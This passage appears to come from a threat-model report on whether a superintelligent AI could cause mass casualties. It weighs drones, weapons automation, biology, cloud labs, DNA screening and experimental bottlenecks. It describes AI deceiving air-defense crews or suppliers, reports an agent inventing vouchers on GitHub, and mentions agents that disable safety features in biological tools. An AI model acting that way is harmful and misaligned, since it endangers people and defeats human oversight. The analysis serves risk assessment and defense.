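If only 0.1% of the drones are ready, the answer falls to 30. These shares are hypothetical, but they show that an attacker could have the password to a huge stockpile and still kill few people with it.

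Launching hundreds of drones does not guarantee hundreds of deaths. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys and 13 missiles at Ukraine, killing at least four people. Ukraine shot down most of what Russia launched, many people were in shelters, and Russia was not aiming every drone at a crowd. A surprise attack on an undefended city could be far deadlier.

Some estimates are much higher. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose figures Maas and colleagues discuss, imagines small autonomous drones that cost $100 each and succeed half the time. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, or about $40 million once he doubles the cost to cover delivery. A state could easily afford that, but preparing the drones would take a lot of labor. At five minutes per drone, the job would take nearly 17,000 hours of work, or about 17 hours for a thousand people.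 Seizing drones that were already prepared would avoid that work, but nobody is known to keep 200,000 of them loaded and ready for a network command.

A few hundred deaths might not require a swarm. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes took only minutes to mistake an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shoot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending. A superintelligence that could mislead an air defense crew might therefore cause a similar number of deaths in a single incident. It would need a crew that already expected an attack and had missiles ready to fire, and separate radar or radio checks could still expose the deception.

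### More automation and fewer hands

Militaries have strong reasons to remove people from this process. Jamming breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers are adding software that can finish the attack without the pilot. This also lets one operator supervise many drones. The US Navy has discussed how to deal with swarms of up to a million drones, which no navy could fly with one pilot each. If everyone's weapons get faster, a country may also expect to lose if it waits for human approval. A 2017 survey cited by Maas and colleagues had already counted 49 deployed weapon systems that could select and engage targets without an operator.

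Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, which can identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

Such accidents also give militaries a reason to keep control of their weapons. The people closest to a weapon that misfires are usually its owner's soldiers, so commanders want to be able to switch it off. Maas and colleagues add that high-profile failures can reduce enthusiasm for new weapons, that armed forces adopt technology slowly, and that political campaigns have limited other weapons, such as blinding lasers. Autonomy can also make a weapon harder to hijack. If a drone needs no signal after takeoff, an intruder can't take it over in flight by hijacking its signal, although anyone who corrupted its software beforehand would be harder to stop.

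The case for keeping people in the launch process is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for drones. A government with submarines at sea gains little by launching a few minutes sooner and could lose everything by launching in error. With drones, a mistake does less harm and a delay can lose a battle, so drones will probably lose their human barriers first. Storing drones in sealed containers, already charged and armed, would remove the largest physical bottleneck for an attacker, because the owners would have done the preparation. The danger from a seized network would then grow with the number of loaded containers that can open without anyone on site, even if the total number of drones stayed the same.

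## Could remote laboratories do the biological work that needs hands?

Accounts of how an AI without a body might cause mass deaths focus mostly on biology, because an infectious agent multiplies inside its victims and can spread from them to other people. A very small physical act could therefore harm a great many people, whereas other routes require a full chemical tank or thousands of loaded drones.

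An outbreak grows fast but not instantly. If cases doubled every four days, a rate chosen only for illustration, one case would become about a thousand in 40 days (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In the case of Covid-19, the World Health Organization had counted 4,291 deaths by March 11, 2020, about ten weeks after China reported the first cluster of cases. A new disease could therefore kill hundreds of people within weeks, as the strong claim requires. Unlike a missile, it would also leave governments some time to respond, and some outbreaks die out by chance.

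Somebody has to make the agent first. Policy reports divide the work into broad stages, and each has its own kind of barrier.

| Stage | What it involves | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Deciding what to make and planning the work | Knowledge, and predictions that may be wrong |
| Acquisition | Getting materials and equipment | Licenses, customer checks, suppliers who refuse |
| Production | Making the agent | Hands-on skill and a working laboratory |
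| Testing | Finding out whether it does what the designer expected | Slow experiments that often fail |
| Release | Exposing people to it | Physical presence and conditions nobody fully controls |

Only design is mostly thinking. A superintelligence could place orders online as well, but the last three stages need people or machines on site.

### A cult with money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard these stages can be even for a rich and determined group. By the mid-1990s it had tens of thousands of followers and assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. Its trained scientists included a head of biology who had been a graduate student at Kyoto University. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but caused no confirmed deaths.

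The cult had trouble at nearly every stage. Some of its starting material was harmless, its products were poor, and its equipment did not spread them well. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed cult members for a 2011 study. They blamed much of the failure on a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by working beside someone who already has it.

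Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve gas killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, counting those who died of their injuries years later. But the factory it built to make the gas by the tonne never worked properly.

A superintelligence would probably have caught some of Aum's mistakes, such as working with harmless material. It would have found mistakes of technique harder to catch remotely, and it would first have had to find helpers as loyal as the cult's.

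### Beginners with chatbots

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a chatbot could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

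For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could spend four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA, together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could not ask another person for help.

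The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The chatbots may still have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a modest reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling, though the model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers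 chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at the success rates it found. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that there was no difference.

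Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a tool. But missing hand skills were not the only barrier. The chatbots also got facts wrong, especially in the DNA task, and a later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Better models would make fewer of these errors, but we can't tell from the trial how many more beginners would then have succeeded.

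### From novices to a superintelligence

The trial is weak evidence about a superintelligence, partly because the models it tested are now well over a year old. The beginners also had to know what to ask and when to distrust an answer. Using the chatbots more did not make them more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the chatbot group never showed a model a picture of their work. A superintelligence could direct each step instead of waiting for questions, ask for photographs, and look for someone with training rather than accept whoever answered an advertisement.

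Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The participants had a finished laboratory, all the materials and a legitimate reason to be there. They did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant could have set up a laboratory or carried out such a project alone.

The time the practical work took is the result that applies best here. Most participants attended nearly every session for eight weeks, and nine of the 153 finished the core tasks. An excellent teacher might shorten this a great deal, but the students would still have to practice, and the cells would grow no faster.

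AI companies test their models mostly for how much they could help human attackers. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help attackers create new ones that could do far more damage than past disasters. Anthropic has used stronger safeguards against the first risk since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 posed it. In the June 2026 system card (a safety report on a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology since July 2025, a level that also concerns help for people with basic training.

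These are the companies' own judgments, and they rely heavily on written tests and expert opinion. The participants in Hong and colleagues' study had models that beat experts on such tests, but few finished the laboratory work. A company can therefore judge a model to be past a threshold while most beginners who use it still fail in the laboratory. Companies have good reason to act before beginners start to succeed, but neither threshold covers an AI that does the work without a human attacker.

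### Laboratories for hire

A cloud laboratory might let an AI do without the beginner altogether. Customers of these automated laboratories plan an experiment in the provider's software, and robots carry it out. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, describe how this usually works:

1. The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information.
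2. The customer specifies the experiment and either sends in samples or uses the provider's stock.
3. The robots run the experiment. Many providers show the data almost as it arrives, and the customer can often make changes along the way.
4. The provider sends a report and sometimes ships back physical products.

An AI agent could do nearly all of the customer's part, which consists of filling in forms, writing instructions and reading data. But the agent would need a believable identity, and somebody would have to receive any products the provider sent back.

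Estimates of the number of remote laboratories vary. The author Rob Reid said on Sam Harris's podcast that there were dozens and perhaps a hundred. A 2025 RAND report found 15 organizations worldwide, many of which run automated laboratories for their own use or offer only specialized services. Only a handful, including Emerald Cloud Lab and Ginkgo Bioworks in the United States, sell general access to outsiders. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and new customers usually work with the company's staff to adapt their experiments for the robots.

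Brockmann and colleagues note that the robots in remote laboratories can't perform every technique, and that remote data can't fully replace a person who watches the experiment and spots mistakes early. Customers also need laboratory experience to set sensible goals and foresee what will go wrong. A superintelligence might supply that experience from its own knowledge, but it could not make a robot perform a technique it wasn't built for.

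Brockmann and colleagues expect cloud laboratories to help a weapons maker mainly with development and testing. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone could produce military quantities in one without detection. That is more reassuring for poisons than for contagious diseases, which can spread without a military stockpile. The other obstacles they list, including access to critical materials and the means of spreading an agent, apply to both.

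### GPT-5 orders 36,000 mixtures

The most detailed public example of an AI running experiments in a cloud laboratory is harmless. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston and asked it to make one protein more cheaply. The protein glows green, which makes it easy to measure. Scientists can produce it without living cells by mixing DNA with cell machinery, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The best recipe is hard to find because the ingredients affect one another.

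GPT-5 designed plates with hundreds of tiny wells, most of them holding a test mixture. A program rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 analyzed the results, wrote notes interpreting them and designed the next round. People made changes throughout.

| Round | Plates | What people did |
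|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Gave GPT-5 no earlier results; altered some solutions so that the robots could measure them out accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the first results |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the DNA and the cell extract; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper that held the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | Kept much the same approach |
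| 6 | 128 | Scored GPT-5's reasoning against a guide by human experts |

The six rounds took six months, the last three just two months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues also give a smaller count for the six rounds, 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. By the end, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and each liter of mixture yielded 27% more protein.

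GPT-5 did useful work. It suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important, and it did so before seeing the paper that reported their value. Only two of its 480 plates had basic design errors that nobody caught beforehand, though the checking program had already filtered out other bad designs.

But only part of the 40% reduction is due to GPT-5. The $698 per gram is another laboratory's published figure, and people gave GPT-5 the record paper halfway through. The cost per liter of mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,283 ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per liter). Roughly four fifths of that saving came from using less cell extract and DNA, and the standard procedure set the amounts of both. GPT-5 helped find recipes that yielded more protein with less of the expensive ingredients, and the staff's better DNA and extract probably helped too.

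The staff also did most of the work that needs hands. They grew the bacteria for the cell extract, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They wrote every program that controlled the robots' movements, while GPT-5 chose only what went into the wells. Even the $422 result came from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' own plates, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein per liter, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture.

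This was also close to an ideal job for robots, because it involved thousands of nearly identical tests whose results a machine could read from the glow. OpenAI acknowledges that the experiment covered one protein and one production system, and that people were still needed to handle the ingredients and improve the procedure. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. Many biological projects involve fewer repetitions and more unusual steps, so they suit current robots much less well. Six 20-hour waits come to only five days, so the reactions probably account for little of the six months. Better automation might shorten the rest considerably.

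### Who can refuse an order

Companies that make DNA to order are the most important suppliers for this question, because much of modern biology starts with a sequence typed into a computer. Responsible companies compare each order with known pathogens and toxins. If an order looks worrying, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes this screening from inside the industry and asks Congress to make it compulsory. He points out that screening costs money and delays orders, so companies that skip it can win business from those that don't. He adds that one careless supplier can make the others' screening ineffective.

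The rules became stricter on November 5, 2026, when the White House issued a new national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and run all but the shortest orders through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked. The institute will also test the suppliers with simulated attacks. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

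The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later president could change it. It also does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress could close the gap, but neither had passed as of mid-November. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the Senate version would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers.

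Suppliers in other countries matter too, since DNA is easy to ship. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. It argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen orders and customers, and 90% will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the industry meets both targets, some suppliers will not screen and some dangerous orders will get through.

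AI may also make screening harder. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats can miss a design unlike any of them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the novice trial, reports that upgraded software can detect some sequences that AI has altered, but needs continual updating. It is still worth having people ask who the customer is and what the order is for, because those questions do not depend on recognizing the sequence.

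Cloud laboratories have fewer established routines for preventing misuse. Export controls can require a license for sending dangerous materials or certain technical data abroad, but Brockmann and colleagues found that young biotechnology companies often know little about these rules. Much of what a cloud laboratory produces may also count as basic research, which is generally exempt. The main protection today is probably that each provider has few customers and its staff talk to them.

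### Skill or permission

Automation has so far mostly shifted the barrier from hands-on skill toward permission, rather than removing it. In Boston, somebody still loaded the machines. The customer did not need to know how, but did need the consent of a company whose staff knew who was asking and what the experiment was for. As laboratories become more automated, customers will need less skill and depend more on permission.

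This change could favor a superintelligence, which can't practice with its hands but can try to get permission by lying. The 2026 evidence on how well that works is mixed. One of AISI's agents invented several people to vouch for its code on GitHub, but a maintainer still rejected the code. Mythos 5 could not get a phone number. Biological suppliers can ask for proof that is harder to fake than an online profile, such as a license, a known delivery address or a call to the institution. A better liar would defeat some of these checks, and a bribed or deceived employee at a real laboratory could pass many of them with real credentials.

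An intruder could also try to take over an automated laboratory instead of ordering work as a customer. Agents that broke into Hugging Face might one day break into a laboratory's computers and change what its robots do. They would still be limited to the materials staff had loaded, and people in the building could notice that the machines were running an unauthorized experiment. The Frontier Model Forum worries that more autonomous agents will make harmful work harder to detect and interrupt. It also reports that agents may ignore or disable safety features inside individual biological tools, so it wants independent checks outside those tools, including DNA screening.

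These checks are useful against a superintelligence because nobody has to be as clever as it is to apply them. A supplier can refuse an order because the customer has no good explanation for it. But a refusal protects people only if the other suppliers also refuse, and a determined system could approach far more suppliers than any human buyer would. Reporting suspicious orders to a central authority matters almost as much as refusing them, because the authority could then see that several companies had received the same strange request.

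Permission would also matter much less if the equipment became cheap enough for helpers to own. Small machines already let laboratories make some DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a commercial supplier. The new American policy requires such machines, if bought with federal research money, to block any job that verified screening software has not authorized. General laboratory robots are harder to control in this way because they mostly move liquids, and the same movements can serve a harmless experiment or a dangerous one. For now, these robots need skilled people to set them up and keep them running, so a helper who bought one would again need much of the skilled labor that the cloud laboratory had provided.

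## Can greater intelligence make up for slow experiments?

Greater intelligence does not make cells grow faster, so a superintelligence that needed to grow some would have to wait like anyone else. The time it would need to prepare an attack therefore depends partly on how many experiments it could avoid through reasoning.

### An hour at the grocery store

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be lethal, but they agree that experiments would slow it down. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the store. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to an hour and 12 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster.

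The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. In what engineers now call Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects and s is how many times faster it makes that share. For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10, so

S = 1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/10) = 2.5

However fast the car is, S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 3 in this example, because the hour in the store remains. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a civilization of brilliant people who think 10,000 times faster than we do. If the car were likewise 10,000 times faster than the horse, the travel would take less than a second, but the trip would still take an hour.

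They reply that a clever shopper would also spend less time in the store. If she halves that hour, perhaps by planning her route through the aisles, the trip with the original car takes 12 + 30 = 42 minutes, about 4.3 times faster than the trip on horseback. Halving the time in the store saves more time than making the car a thousand times faster. It also raises the maximum speedup a faster car could give from 3 times to 6 times, and she can raise that limit further only by cutting more time in the store.

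### Ways to skip a test

The easiest way to save time on experiments is to reread old results. Astronomers had known since the 1850s that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure for this shift in 1915, so careful readers had good reason to believe the theory before astronomers tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the wait for the eclipse held up no real progress. But Einstein's 1911 prediction of how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight was half the correct figure. He corrected it by working out the rest of the theory, which supports their argument, but for four years nobody could tell that the prediction was wrong.

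Mercury was a lucky case because astronomers had recorded its position for centuries. Data can't be reanalyzed if nobody collected it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. An attacker would often lack much more basic facts, such as how worn a particular pump is.

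Simulation can replace some experiments. The unsigned explainer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?* points out that a simulation can often be useful without getting the finest details of the physics right. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work. But it was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent about 50 years measuring. No comparable set of measurements exists for most things an inventor might want to predict.

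Without data, a program can try to calculate from the laws of physics, but exact calculation is hopeless for anything large. A full description of n interacting particles, each with two possible states, can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Scientists therefore use approximations. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist, says even these can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. A superintelligence would presumably find better approximations. It could also stick to designs that are easy to predict, much as an engineer uses standard steel beams.

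In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every day, a measurement 1,000 times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Amodei concludes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers. Chaos is less of a problem for an attacker than for an engineer, because someone who wants to cause harm may not care exactly where it falls, but it becomes more of a problem if the plan needs ten people to react in the right way, one after another.

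Running many experiments at once is another way to save time, if later ones don't depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project has ten steps with two options each, and the right option at each step depends on the earlier choices. If a test takes two weeks, testing one step at a time takes 20 weeks. Testing every combination at once would take two weeks but require 1,024 tests, and a project with 20 steps would require more than a million. Good theory could rule out most of these in advance, but the rest would still need equipment, materials and staff. In their experiment, GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures but still needed six rounds.

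An inventor can also prepare for several possibilities instead of testing which one is true. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the GPS satellites, which engineers built to work whether or not Einstein was right about time. That was fairly easy because there were only two possibilities and the engineers knew both. Nobody can prepare for a problem they haven't thought of, although a superintelligence would presumably think of more problems than people do.

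Space probes show how far careful thought can go when trial and error is too expensive. Engineers can't send someone to repair a probe at Saturn, so they spend years getting it right before launch, and many probes work the first time. But much of that time goes into physical tests on Earth, where engineers shake the probe, freeze it and run it in a vacuum. They also prefer parts that have already flown.

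### A factor of ten

Amodei's essay lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. All except the constraints from people apply to an attacker as much as to anyone else. Those constraints are mostly laws, ethics and institutions, which he expects a well-behaved AI to respect. A hostile AI would not respect them, but it would still have to wait for people to answer its messages, a delay he counts under the speed of the outside world.

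Amodei expects most of the limits to loosen over time. For example, an AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He also thinks a shortage of good ideas has held biology back more than slow experiments have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize it could edit genes. So he guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

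By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the part of the work that thinking can't shorten takes up at most 10% of the original time, and a hundredfold speed-up only if it takes up at most 1%. Amodei is in effect guessing that the figure for biology is between 1% and 10%. He has worked as a biologist, so this is an informed guess, but nobody has measured it. With a tenfold speed-up, a project that would otherwise take ten years would still take one.

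Some expect experiments to matter more than he does, and others less. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* looks at chip research, robotics and biomedicine, and concludes that the number of experiments people can run will most likely set the pace of progress. In the LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubts that anyone can confidently rule out a way around a given bottleneck, since AI could put far more thought into it than humanity has ever put into anything. That is a good reason not to call a quick attack impossible, but people who say one would succeed need to show at least one route on which every slow step has a shortcut.

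### Wright brothers territory

The blogger Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, tried to estimate the delay from the history of inventions. He was replying to Yudkowsky, whom readers often call EY. People sometimes build things very quickly. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter jet in 143 days, and Apple launched the iPod 290 days after the first designs. But these projects used decades of earlier work. Inventions with little to build on took much longer:

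- The Wright brothers needed 4 years to fly, and mass-produced airplanes took another 23.
- Submarines took 63 years to get from a working prototype to one that sank a warship.
- The atomic bomb came 40 years after Einstein's first paper on relativity.
- Vaccines based on messenger RNA took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis to mass production.

Sokolsky argues that a superintelligence would need people to do its physical work for a very long time, and that they would slow its research to roughly the usual pace. He predicts that it would take at least 30 years to become independent of human supply chains.

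Sokolsky's intervals are poor measures of how long experiments take, because they include long periods when few people were trying. One commenter makes this point about submarines. The atomic bomb is a clearer case, since physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. Sokolsky's examples also mix the time it took to make something work with the time it took to make it cheap enough to sell, and only the first would matter to an attacker.

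His argument about diminishing returns is better. He cites economists who found that keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971. A superintelligence would also run out of easy discoveries. But millions of copies could supply a lot of extra effort, so diminishing returns would slow them less than a test that takes a fixed number of weeks.

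Sokolsky's 30-year estimate, even if it is right, is for an AI that wants to survive without humans. He accepts that an AI indifferent to its own survival could act sooner, but he thinks its options would be either things people can already do or inventions that need the same slow development. Nearly all of his argument therefore applies to an AI that must invent a weapon to cause mass casualties, but little of it applies to one that uses an existing hazard.

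### A pair of carbon atoms

Yudkowsky's scenario, which Sokolsky was criticizing, relied on microscopic machines that copy themselves, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler explored in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler's machines would build things by putting individual atoms or molecules in place. A superintelligence that had them would need far fewer human helpers, so a lot depends on how long it would take to invent them.

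In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such machines are possible because living cells already contain something similar. Algae are tiny factories that run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Evolution can keep only changes that help right away, so it misses many designs an engineer could find, and machines better than cells should be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that inventing them would mostly require thinking and that the testing would not have to take very long. They add that their book's argument doesn't depend on this guess.

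Algae show that self-copying machines can exist, but not how many failed experiments it would take to build a new kind. The best evidence on that comes from researchers who tried to start building Drexler's machines in the 2000s. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes their plan to begin by placing a single pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The researchers expected to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030.

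Most of their work was simulation. In one study, a simulated tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind in four out of five attempts. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same tool succeeded every time. Only an experiment could show which was right, so Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham set out to work with real diamond. After ten months they had a few blurry images of the surface. They needed clear images to tell whether they had placed any atoms, so they switched to silicon, which is easier to handle.

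One problem was the microscope's tip. When it lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back, which was frustratingly slow. A superintelligence might have predicted this from the scientific literature and started with silicon. It would have had more trouble knowing which simulation to trust, because nobody had the measurements to check the simulations against.

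The physicist who tells this story guesses that Drexler's machines are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Earlier forecasts were far too optimistic, including Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that the machines would arrive by 2010. But one commenter on the post points out that forecasts about human researchers don't show what a superintelligence could do. He thinks a million superintelligences would have about a 50% chance of producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory, and that they might do it within a few years. The physicist replies that human laboratory workers would slow them down, and that an automated laboratory would take years to build.

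Both admit to guessing. Even the commenter's faster version assumes that a whole nation follows orders to do the physical work, and he allows up to a couple of years for the automated laboratory alone. Such a project would be very hard to hide. New kinds of nanotechnology are therefore a weak basis for claiming that a superintelligence could cause mass casualties quickly, although this doesn't show that they are impossible.

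### Two days in January

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an example of a project in which the thinking took almost no time. The dates below come from Gigafact and from *Moderna’s mRNA Vaccine Against COVID-19 Receives FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) by Stéphane Bancel, the company's chief executive. They start on January 11, 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

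| Stage | Finished | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | January 13 | 2 |
| Make the first batch for human trials | February 7 | 25 |
| Check and ship the batch | February 24 | 17 |
| Give the first volunteer a dose | March 16 | 21 |
| Complete three phases of trials and get authorization | December 18 | 277 |

If the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived in 340 days instead of 342, less than 1% sooner.

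Caution accounted for most of the remaining time. Volunteers in the first trial got two doses 28 days apart, and the last trial had 30,000 participants, some of whom had to catch the disease before researchers could compare the vaccine with a placebo. No amount of intelligence could have sped up these trials, but they were necessary only because regulators wanted proof that the vaccine was safe and effective. Amodei thinks about two months should have been enough. Someone who cared about neither proof nor safety could have started injecting people in early February, after a physical delay of less than four weeks.

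The first design also worked, which favors Yudkowsky and Soares, but it relied on years of earlier experiments. Bancel writes that Moderna had been developing the technology for ten years and had tested other vaccines of this type on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials. Government scientists had spent years working out which part of such viruses a vaccine should copy. An attacker who skips the trials can save most of a year but has to rely on the first attempt working, which is much more likely with a familiar method than with a new one.

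### Genomes and new drugs

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a person's DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after scientists used better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the final two years.

Engineers shrank this bottleneck by making the machines many times faster, but the project as a whole finished only about 1.15 times faster than planned (15 ÷ 13) because they first had to spend years developing those machines. Caution explains little of the delay, since even an attacker satisfied with a rough draft would have needed until 2000, or about ten years instead of 13. The 2003 version still lacked about 8% of the genome, and scientists filled most of the gaps only in 2022, when new machines could read much longer stretches of DNA.

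AI has shortened the start of drug development much more than the later stages. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug against it, rentosertib. It had a candidate ready for final laboratory and animal tests in about 18 months, instead of the usual several years. Human trials began around 2022, and the company published results from a mid-stage trial of 71 patients in 2025. Those patients took the drug for only 12 weeks, so most of the three years went on safety steps, recruitment, permissions and analysis, much of which an attacker could skip.

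Success rates in human trials give less reason to think that AI can replace testing. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase, which mainly checks safety and is where many ordinary drugs fail. Only about 40% passed the second phase, which checks whether a drug helps patients, and that is close to the usual rate. Very few of the drugs had reached the second phase, so that figure could easily change. So far, AI seems to have become better at designing molecules than at predicting how they will affect a disease, so a developer who skipped the trials would not know which drugs worked.

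### More code, few more programs

Software development may still have slow steps, even though it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or concrete to cure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI coding tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. It tracked work from the first lines of code to a release, a finished version for people to use. The table shows how much output rose among developers who had adopted all three kinds of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

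| Output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the later stages, where people still review changes and decide what to publish. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

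They estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between AI output and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and zero would mean not at all. Amdahl's law corresponds to 0.5, so the human stages hold software back even more than the hour in the store holds back the shopper. Take a simplified stage in which code and human effort start out equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, an unlimited supply of code would multiply the output of that stage by at most

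(1/2)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

if human effort stayed the same, while Amdahl's law would allow it to double.

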